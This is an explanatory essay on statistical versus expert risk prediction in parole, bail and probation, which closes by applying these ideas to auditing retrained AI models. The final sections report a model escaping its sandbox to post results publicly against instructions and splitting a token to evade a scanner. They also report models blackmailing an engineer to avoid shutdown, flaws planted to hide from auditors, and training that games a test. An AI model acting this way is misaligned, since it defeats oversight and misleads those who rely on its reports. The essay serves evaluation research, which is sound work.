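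A deeper problem is that these data contain no information about how much risk varies within a group. A population in which everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending would produce the same results as one in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If researchers picked two people at random from either population, there would be a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples would not help, because researchers can only tell the populations apart by observing the same people repeatedly. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, but nobody can release Hale five times under the same conditions and count how often he is violent.

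Imrey and Dawid therefore call an actuarial forecast "individualized" rather than individual. It uses some facts about Hale, but it is still the average for people who share them. Any other method has the same limit, so a board that insisted on a narrow margin of error for Hale's personal risk would have to stop assessing risk.

Part of the criticism by Hart and colleagues remains valid. All nine people in the VRAG's top category were violent again, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Hart and colleagues also found that the margins of error of neighbouring categories overlapped so much that the VRAG distinguished only three levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid used the trend across all nine categories to narrow the margins, and found five levels by the same standard. Larger samples would narrow the margins further.

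Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, turns the VRAG's figures into a betting game to show how a group's rate can guide a single decision. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next coin drawn from a jar was minted in Denver. Of the 116 coins drawn so far from the fifth jar, 41 were minted in Denver, so a ticket that pays a dollar if the next one was too should cost about 35 cents. A sister who believed the chance could be anything from 3% to 91% would not know what to pay, and would soon lose money to the other.

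A risk score can't show for certain whether one person will reoffend, but it can still inform a decision about that person. Mossman argues that people assess risks in order to decide what to do when they don't know what will happen. He also warns that past rates are a sound guide to a new person's risk only if that person comes from a similar population.

The sisters can also disagree without either making a mistake. In the fourth jar, 19 of 111 draws, or 17%, were Denver pennies. One sister knows that the share changes steadily from jar to jar, so she also uses the results from the other jars and gets a higher estimate.

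### When equally accurate models disagree

Prisoners can get different forecasts for a similar reason. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, an instrument that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They used records of past releases to build 78 new points systems that weighted the same facts quite differently but were almost equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. They then applied all 78 to 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom went back to prison for a new offence within five years.

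Each system gave a yes-or-no prediction, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people. For the rest, the prediction depended on which system the prison chose. Most of those people had scores near the cutoff, where a small change in the weights can move someone across it. Two systems picked at random disagreed on 9% of people, which is less than researchers have often found with other data.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 systems, so that a person counts as a likely reoffender only if every system classifies them as one. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for an ordinary points system built from the same data. But it missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%. Among the 1,881 people, that means about 200 fewer wrongly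 flagged and 75 more reoffenders missed.

The rule of taking each person's lowest score was also more accurate overall, but it may not be elsewhere. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the data used to build the systems included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. Systems built from such data tend to flag too many people, and taking the lowest score offsets some of that. The rule also becomes more lenient as more systems are added, since an extra system can lower someone's minimum score but never raise it. A prison that wants to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt could do so more openly by using one system and raising its cutoff.

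### From a probability to a decision

A forecast of 35% doesn't tell the board whether to release Hale. The board also has to decide how bad each possible mistake would be. Let the cost of detaining someone who would have harmed nobody be 1, and the cost of releasing someone who then commits a violent offence be *k*. If the probability of violence is *p*, the expected cost of release is *kp* and the expected cost of detention is 1 − *p*. Detention has the lower expected cost when

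*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

| Releasing a violent person, compared with detaining a harmless one | Detain if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| One third as bad | 75% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% |

For Hale, the break-even value of *k* is about 1.9. If two boards agree about his risk, one that considers a release that leads to violence four times as bad as a needless detention should keep him in prison, and one that considers them equally bad should release him. Marsh's 12.8% would justify detention only if *k* were above 6.8.

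Hale's 35% comes from 400 prisoners, so the true rate for his group is probably between 30% and 40%. By the formula, the break-even value of *k* is 2.3 at 30% and 1.5 at 40%. This uncertainty could change the decision of a board that sets *k* at about 2, but not the decision of a board that sets it at 1 or 4.

How bad a mistake is depends on the offence. Imrey and Dawid point out that if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder within a week, most people would at least consider acting, although a coin toss would predict the outcome just as well. The law sometimes sets the threshold for acting, but vaguely. Several American states allow courts to confine a person who is "likely" to commit sexual violence, and courts disagree about what probability "likely" means. If it means more than 50%, Marsh's score is far below the threshold.

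A real board has more than two choices. It could release Hale with a clinic place and weekly drug tests, which might reduce both harms. Keeping him in prison may only postpone the danger, since his sentence ends in two years. Some people object to confining anyone on the basis of such a calculation. Mossman agrees, but treats this as a moral objection that does not affect whether the probabilities are accurate.

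### Fairness between groups

A cutoff can also affect two groups differently. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, the instrument that lay people matched in Dressel and Farid's experiment. The analysis used the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked for new charges over two years. Of those whom COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. For violent crime the figure was 20%. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated likely to reoffend. COMPAS also gave white defendants mistaken low ratings more often. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

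One might want the same share of people labeled high-risk to reoffend in each of two groups. One might also want equal error rates, so that people who don't reoffend are as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other, and people who do are as likely to be missed. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no instrument can meet both conditions unless it makes no mistakes.

The instrument had equal error rates in both prisons, but people labelled high risk had a 61% chance of reoffending in one and a 21% chance in the other. Suppose the developers change the cutoffs and items so that 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend in each prison, while the instrument still catches 70% of reoffenders. In the prison where 40% of people reoffend, it will correctly flag 280 people and wrongly flag 187, or 31% of those who would not reoffend. In the other prison, it will correctly flag 70 and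 wrongly flag 47, or 5% of those who would not reoffend.

A difference in base rates may not explain the whole gap in Broward County. Angwin and colleagues found that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to be rated at higher risk of any new crime after controlling for criminal history, later offending, age and sex. COMPAS may have used other facts that this analysis left out. The base rates are also uncertain because they are based on arrests, which depend partly on how closely police watch each group.

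## When to depart from the score

In an example that Recht takes from Meehl's 1954 book, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it should put his chance near zero. Grove and Meehl, in whose version the professor wears a hip cast, explain why this exception is sound. Anyone can see the cast, everyone knows that a man who can't move will stay at home, and nobody included the injury in the table because it is rare.

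An assessor who wants to override a prisoner's risk level can ask whether her reason is as good as the broken leg. Suppose a nerve disease leaves Martin Hale unable to move his arms or legs, and two doctors can confirm the diagnosis. His 35% forecast comes from 400 earlier prisoners, few if any of them paralysed, and he can no longer hold up a shop with a knife. The board should put his risk of violence close to zero, despite his score. The exception depends on the offence and the illness. A disease that affected only Colin Marsh's legs would not stop him from exposing himself, and a disease that doctors expected to cure within months would hardly change a three-year forecast.

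Suppose instead that Hale tells a prison officer he is going to kill the dealer who sold him heroin. Such statements are rare, and the officer can write this one down word for word. But its effect on the forecast is uncertain, because people make threats in anger and then don't act on them, so it doesn't justify a forecast near 100%. If Hale now has a 10% chance of killing the dealer, and the board considers a killing 20 times as bad as detaining a harmless man, the threshold for detention is 4.8% by the formula in the previous section. The board should therefore keep him in prison, or at least warn the dealer, even though Hale will probably do nothing.

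Unlike a broken leg, a moving expression of remorse is a weak reason to depart from the score. Remorse is common at parole hearings and hard to verify, and a man who is sincerely sorry can still relapse and rob someone. Like Hale's job offer, it is probably already reflected in the 35%.

### Why exceptions usually fail

Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to argue that experts tend to be wrong when they depart from a rule's forecast. Suppose a psychologist and a rule each make a yes-or-no forecast for 100 prisoners and agree on 80. They will be equally accurate on those 80. On each of the other 20, exactly one of them is right, so if the psychologist is right about 12, she will make four more correct forecasts than the rule. Experts have seldom been more accurate than rules, so they can't usually have been right in most of their disagreements. However, about half of the studies Grove and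 Meehl reviewed found nearly equal accuracy, which suggests that in those studies the experts were right in about half of the disagreements.

They also concede that in most disagreements with the rule, the psychologist may have noticed nothing special and simply weighed the same facts differently. Suppose she spotted something like a broken leg in four of the 20 cases and was right every time, but was right in only five of the other 16. She would be right in nine cases and the rule in 11. If she stopped making exceptions in those four cases but kept her other habits, she would be right in only five. If she followed the rule except in those four cases, she would be right in 15.

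Grove and Meehl allowed exceptions to the actuarial rule but advised clinicians to set a high threshold for them. In 1996 they said they knew of no study that had tested whether making exceptions in clear cases improves accuracy. They also warned that people remember the cases in which overriding the rule would have corrected an error and forget those in which it would have made a correct forecast wrong.

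### What happens when officers override

Many actuarial instruments let an assessor change the final risk level, unlike structured professional judgment, where the assessor's own rating is the intended result. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight instruments for adults and young people. When assessors changed people's risk levels, the original levels predicted reoffending better (AUC 0.674) than the new ones (AUC 0.593).

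Part of that fall may be due to lost detail. If an officer moves three people from low, moderate and high to "very high", the instrument's ranking of them is lost, and their AUC becomes 0.5 even if all three deserved closer attention. A more direct test is whether people whom officers moved up reoffended more than others who started at the same level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of 58,524 assessments in the US federal probation system that checked this. People whose levels officers had changed reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. The officers' reasons evidently added little, unless closer supervision prevented some offences.

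Cohen and colleagues used records of 259,571 people under federal supervision. Officers scored each person on 15 items and could then override the resulting risk level, which they did for 10.6% of people, nearly always upward. Under federal policy, overrides were supposed to be rare, a supervisor had to approve each one, and any that rested on the officer's own discretion needed a full written justification. Even so, the adjusted levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones.

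The officers mostly raised the levels of people with low scores. People convicted of sexual offences made up 3% of everyone under supervision but 26% of those whose level officers changed. Nearly half of all overrides came from a policy that let officers change someone's level because of such a conviction. Unlike a broken-leg exception, this policy applies to a whole category of people whose reoffending rate researchers can easily measure. Within two years, police arrested 13.6% of the people whose level changed under this policy, compared with 18.9% of the full sample.

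Those arrests were for any new crime, so the comparison doesn't show how many of these people committed another sexual offence. An agency may also want to watch them closely because such an offence would be so serious, even if it is unlikely. That is a reasonable way to act on a forecast, but it doesn't justify recording the person as more likely to reoffend.

Canadian officers have shown the same tendency. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) reports that Ontario officers changed the risk category of 15.4% of 40,539 people, and that 94.1% of the changes were upward. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of young people in which officers raised the risk level of 74% of those with sexual offences and 42% of the others. Like the clinicians Monahan described, officers may fear blame for leniency more than for excessive caution.

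Caution does not fully explain why overrides reduce accuracy. In a Quebec study of 3,646 people, officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and the AUC still fell among the people whose levels they changed. In *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 people in the same province, overrides were rare and mostly involved a few combinations of characteristics. If the same combination repeatedly prompts an override, researchers can test whether it predicts reoffending and, if it does, add it to the instrument.

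### RisCanvi in parole decisions

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to assess prisoners when considering parole or short leave. Staff interview the prisoner and rate up to 43 items, and a program converts the ratings into a low, medium or high risk rating. Euronews (2024) cites an outside audit that estimated RisCanvi had directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 staff members called validators check whether the risk level RisCanvi assigns fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a justice department official, estimated that validators agree with RisCanvi at least 95% of the time. The final rating informs the parole decision but doesn't determine it. A prisoner would find it hard to challenge the algorithm's result, because judges treat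 the decision as the prison administration's.

An agreement rate of 95% could mean that the program is usually right or that validators seldom question it. In official figures from 2014, before the department adjusted the cutoffs, more than four in five people with a medium or high rating did not reoffend. Validators who accepted nearly every rating at that time would have left most of these false alarms in place, but to correct them they would have had to know which ratings were wrong.

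Staff can also override a program without leaving a record. In group discussions with researchers, Catalan prison professionals said they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another so that the total matches their own view of the prisoner. The official figures would count such a case as agreement with the program.

The same researchers tested whether a score improves people's forecasts. In 2020 and 2021 they asked 609 people to predict violent reoffending in 11 cases modelled on real Catalan prisoners. Most came from a website that pays study participants, but 68 were data scientists, criminology students or professionals, including prison staff. After making a forecast, most participants saw the result of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could change their answer. Among the 68, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Those with expertise in crime or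 prisons revised 37% of their forecasts, while the data scientists revised 13%.

Few of the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the algorithm alone had an AUC of about 0.75 on these cases. People therefore seem to forecast better with a score than without one, but there is no evidence from the experiment that they improve on the score. They had little chance to do so, because they saw only the 23 facts that the algorithm used and could not have discovered a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked.

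### Judges who beat the algorithm

Better evidence for discretion comes from bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and past convictions, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and made a harsher decision for 12% of those it recommended releasing.

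Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they made the comparison at equal release rates and used lenient judges' cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the city had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores.

On average, the judges' departures raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their exceptions at random. About six judges, or 10%, did better than the algorithm.

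These judges had about as much experience as the rest, and departed from the recommendation about as often and for defendants with similar records. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also treated an out-of-state address as a serious warning sign, although it predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

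In Goldberg's study, most psychologists did worse than equations that imitated them. The weaker judges also did worse than a model trained to predict their decisions from the recorded facts. The stronger judges did better than the model of themselves, so their departures from their usual pattern must have contained insight.

The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, so the insight probably didn't come from watching defendants' faces. The report included facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the person was homeless and whether a pretrial officer had noted a threat to a victim.

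The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so the city could not give those judges more freedom and bind the rest to the algorithm. A judge therefore needs better evidence than a few remembered successes to trust her own departures from the algorithm.

### Why the findings differ

The bail study and the probation studies both found that the average departure does harm. They differ mainly because Angelova and colleagues could also estimate how much skill varied among judges. An average over thousands of probation officers could hide a skilled minority.

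When federal officers departed from the score, they nearly always moved people to a higher risk level, often because of the type of offence, whereas almost half of bail judges' departures were toward release. The judges also had to predict what would happen in the months before a trial. A person's current housing or mental health may matter more over that period than over the two or three years of a typical reoffending study.

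The bail results fit Grove and Meehl's suggestion that a few good exceptions can be lost among many bad ones. They don't prove it, because the researchers measured all of a judge's departures together, without separating out those based on a specific fact. Departures also can't correct for everything that makes a score arbitrary. For instance, when equally accurate models disagree about someone near a cutoff, an assessor has no special fact to go on.

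### Whether scores improve decisions

An instrument can beat judges in a simulation and still make no difference in court, because judges may ignore it or follow it only when they already agree. The best way to measure its effect is to give judges the score in some cases and withhold it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment of this kind. In randomly chosen cases, researchers gave the judge who made the first release decision the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation.

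Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the trial of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. These judges made about as many errors as judges who did not see the recommendations, with no significant difference in false positives or false negatives for reoffending. The 70% doesn't show that the advice influenced anyone, since judges who never saw it would often have made the same decision.

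The trial could have missed a small effect. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases, so if the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly four percentage points. The advice may also have been poor. In the same data, the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than the judges did. The result is good evidence that this instrument did little to help these judges, but it doesn't show what a more accurate one would do.

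Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the recommendations of Virginia's sentencing instrument, introduced in 2003, and that its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the instrument recommended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this racial difference as a possible sign of bias. The leniency toward young people may be unrelated to prediction, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think him less to blame.

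The wider evidence is weak. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that using instruments was associated with less imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If the rates without an instrument were 40% for imprisonment and 30% for reoffending, these ratios would correspond to rates of about 30% and 27% with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and agencies that adopted an instrument may have changed other things at the same time.

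A recommendation can also affect a decision in ways that a score alone does not. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because she can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong.

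Pressure on judges to follow the algorithm may not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates barely changed throughout.

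### A procedure for overrides

An agency that wants to allow exceptions should first publish a short list of permitted reasons. Each should be a fact that a second person can check, such as "threatened a named person in the last six months" or "cannot move his arms or legs". "Seems dangerous" should not be on the list. If the agency wants to supervise everyone convicted of a certain offence more closely, it should adopt that as a separate policy and keep their risk levels unchanged.

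The assessor should score the instrument before considering an override. If she then changes the risk level, she should record the new level, the reason, the evidence for it, and her own estimate of the chance of reoffending. She should keep the original score on file with the new level so that a parole board can see both and researchers can compare them later. A colleague should rescore a sample of cases from the file to catch assessors who adjust item scores to get the total they want.

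After a few years the agency can compare people whose level assessors raised for a given reason with people who had the same original scores and no override. The results might look like this, using invented figures:

| Reason for raising the level | People | Reoffended | Similar people without an override | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened a named person | 150 | 40% | 25% | Keep |
| No settled address | 200 | 24% | 25% | Withdraw |
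| Refused to discuss the offence | 300 | 26% | 25% | Withdraw |

The margin of error for the first group is about eight percentage points, so the difference of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Threats would then be a candidate for a new item in the instrument, where they would carry the same weight for everyone. Meehl allowed that a clinician might notice a pattern that statistical methods had missed. But once the clinician can state the pattern, Meehl wrote in a passage Recht quotes, "we can check up on him actuarially".

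An override can also change the outcome the agency is trying to measure, by keeping someone in prison or bringing closer supervision. When the reason for an override is doubtful, such as having no settled address, the agency could randomly choose half the requests and leave those people at their original level. Comparing the two halves would show the override's effect, and comparing the unchanged half with others who had the same scores would show whether the reason predicts reoffending. The agency should not do this with threats to kill, because someone could be killed if the guess is wrong.

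Some reasons will always be too rare to test this way. If three prisoners in ten years are paralysed and none reoffends, that is almost no evidence that paralysis lowers risk, but the agency can keep the reason because doctors can explain why paralysis would do so. For a rare reason without such an explanation, the agency could pool its records with other agencies and leave the risk level unchanged until there are enough cases.

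## Inspection or measurement for a retrained AI system

A company that retrains an AI model after it misbehaves faces a decision much like a parole board's. The company knows what the model did, can examine it, and must judge whether it will do harm when people use it again.

OpenAI faced this decision in 2026 with a model it had built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong when a limited number of staff used it. They told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software barrier meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on a public website, as its benchmark's rules required. On another task it tried to get other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access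 token in its code. The model split the token into two pieces the scanner wouldn't recognise and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour in advance. The company withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. One missed case was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

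The rerun tested the model together with its monitor, much as Martin Hale's psychologist rated his risk assuming he would have a clinic place. The rerun mainly shows how well OpenAI had dealt with faults it already knew about.

### What each method consists of

In **expert inspection**, skilled people examine a system as they see fit and judge it by what they find. Red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour and change their approach as they learn. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations for signs of what its answers don't reveal. Outside reviewers read the company's evidence and question its staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that began working inside the company in 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

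**Systematic measurement** applies a fixed scoring rule to a fixed set of tests or monitored statistics. A test suite puts every model in the same situations and counts the failures, while monitoring counts failures during real use.

Choosing between inspection and measurement confuses who gathers the evidence with how it is combined, two steps that Meehl separated. A red-teamer's discovery can be an item in a fixed rule, such as "don't release the model if anyone gets it to switch off its monitor". A company can also run 50 automated tests and then have a committee discuss the results and decide what they mean, which is clinical judgment applied to measured evidence.

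Automated audits are easy to misclassify for the same reason. One AI model questions another, often choosing each question based on the last answer, and then interprets the answers. Although no person takes part, the auditing model works more like a psychologist conducting an interview than a clerk using Burgess's table. An automated audit is actuarial only if a fixed rule turns its findings into a result.

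### Few past cases, but thousands of trials

Burgess had the records of 3,000 parolees, but nobody has comparable records for retrained models, so a company can't look up how many earlier models with the same score went on to cause harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

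Most of the other conditions for statistical prediction also fail, at least in part. The worst outcomes are so rare that they have no measurable rate. Lesser ones can be hard to check, since a model that hides what it did will be counted as a success, just as a violent man will be if his partner doesn't call the police. Each new model may also differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. OpenAI's previous models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so even a long record of their behaviour would have given little warning of a model that kept trying.

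Weighting every item equally can sometimes make up for a shortage of cases, but only if people know whether each item raises or lowers the risk. With AI models they may not know, because a very low failure rate on a test could mean that the model is safe or that its training taught it to pass that test.

Engineers have one great advantage over parole boards because they can put one model in the same situation thousands of times. Suppose a model fails in 1% of trials. Repeating each situation would show whether every situation carries a 1% risk or one situation in 100 always causes a failure. Imrey and Dawid showed that nobody can make this distinction for prisoners. If one kind of situation is responsible, the company can find it and try to correct how the model handles it. It can also run the model from before the retraining on the same cases.

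### A forecast that can be checked

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest thing to an actuarial table for AI models. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, delete its last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The share of bad answers is the forecast, which researchers compare after the release with the rate in real conversations, graded the same way.

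In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested their simulation method on four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. They also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 and the usual test in seven.

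Williams and colleagues also tested the simulation against a much cruder forecast, which was harder to beat. It assumed that each behaviour would be as common in the latest model, GPT-5.4, as in the previous one. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no more accurate overall. It came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, though chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine. These 11 behaviours are the most relevant to a retrained model, which the company has tried to change, but there are too few of them to establish whether the simulation is the better forecast in such cases.

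The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because the simulated tools behaved differently from the real ones. Calculator hacking does little damage, but a similar error in forecasting a dangerous behaviour could be disastrous.

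The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling 100 million messages a day would have 500 failures a day. Still, OpenAI published its forecasts next to the observed rates, which researchers who test violence instruments have rarely done.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs by itself, once deleted a customer's backups. The company retrains it and then gives it 3,000 independent tasks in which it could make the same mistake. It makes none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

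(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. In general, *n* clean trials put the limit at about 3/*n*, so the company would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

A limit of 0.1% is less impressive than it sounds. If customers give the agent 50,000 such tasks a day, the result is compatible with 50 deletions a day. It also depends on assumptions that real tests often break:

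| What the trials were like | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent trials that resemble real use | 0.1% |
| The grader notices only half of all failures | 0.2% |
| The agent recognises nine out of ten trials as tests and never fails those | 1% |
| 100 situations run 30 times each, with repeats always giving the same result | 3% |

The third row gives the limit for the 300 trials that the agent takes for real work, because only those provide evidence of how it behaves in use. No number of trials will reveal a failure that depends on a condition missing from all of them. For example, if the agent deletes backups only after working for ten hours, 3,000 ten-minute trials will not reveal the problem.

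### Scoring the auditors

A company can only count the kinds of failure it has thought of. Auditors look for other kinds, and researchers can measure how good the auditors are by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it. Clinicians who interview prisoners can't be tested this way, because nobody can create a prisoner who is certain to reoffend.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of an openly available language model. One copy gave in to users who were wrong, another quietly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers made four versions of each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two kinds of training to instil it with two kinds to stop the model from confessing when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made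 ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers had planted the flaw mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

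Extra information sometimes made the audits worse, as it did for Bartlett and Green's psychologists. When the agent could read summaries of earlier automated conversations with the target, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it asked fewer questions of its own and followed up the wrong leads. It also misread one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation as flattery, even though the summaries described the large change directly. The readers of case records in Meehl's book had the same trouble combining what they noticed.

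There is much less evidence about human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 20% to 99%. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only question models from outside could not identify those deliberately underperforming.

These figures could be too high for a real audit, because ten guesses is generous and a deliberately planted flaw may leave clearer traces than an accidental one. They could also be too low, because the auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now out of date, and a stronger one might find more.

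All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the study can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. An auditor who called every model flawed would catch every flaw but be useless. Under the audit protocol proposed in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), auditors should therefore report their false-alarm rate alongside their detection rate.

Suppose companies retrain 1,000 misbehaving models and 10% stay flawed. Auditors catch 75% of the flawed models and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. They will flag 75 flawed models and 90 sound ones, and clear 25 flawed models and 810 sound ones. About 3% of the cleared models are then still flawed. More than half of the flagged models are sound, so a company that hears "flagged" should investigate further before it scraps the model. The 3% depends heavily on figures that nobody knows for real models:

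| Models still flawed after retraining | Flaws that auditors catch | Cleared models that are still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 3% |
| 10% | 58% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% | 9% |
| 40% | 75% | 16% |

If auditors did as well as the agent in *AuditBench* did on the hardest models, their approval would lower the risk only from 10% to 9%.

Repeated audits can let more flawed models pass. Suppose the company responds to each failed audit with superficial retraining that leaves the flaw in place, and submits each model to at most three audits. A flawed model has a 25% chance of passing each audit, so 58% of flawed models will eventually pass, and the share of cleared models that are flawed doubles to 6%. A company should therefore disclose how many times a model failed before it passed.

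Using several auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two auditors who each miss 30% of flaws will both miss 9% if their errors are unrelated, but 30% if they miss the same ones. *Who Audits Whom* explores this with a mathematical model of faults that a developer has overlooked. An outside firm reports between 9% and 90% of these faults, depending on their type, when it audits with an AI from the same family as the developer's. An internal team that uses an AI from a different family reports between 52% and 60%. The researchers chose the inputs instead of measuring them, so the percentages are only illustrations. They do show that coming from outside doesn't make an auditor independent if it relies on the same technology as the developer.

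### Training on the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown how a test can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Its researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and can reach it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model took the unethical option in 22% of trials on average. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind it fell to about 1%.

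Judged by that test alone, the model had become about 20 times safer. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases of this kind, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

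Training worked better when the researchers instead had the model practise advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. This raised the test score by the same amount with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved the results of a separate audit. Because the practice conversations looked little like the test, a better score was more likely to mean that the model's behaviour had changed.

A model can learn to pass a test without otherwise improving, much as a prisoner can learn to show remorse, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, including narrow habits that work only on the test. The problem could grow as companies automate training. Anthropic has had Claude train other models by itself to improve their results on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).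 An automated search for higher scores may find methods that improve behaviour, methods that improve only the score, or both, so the company needs tests that were not used in the search.

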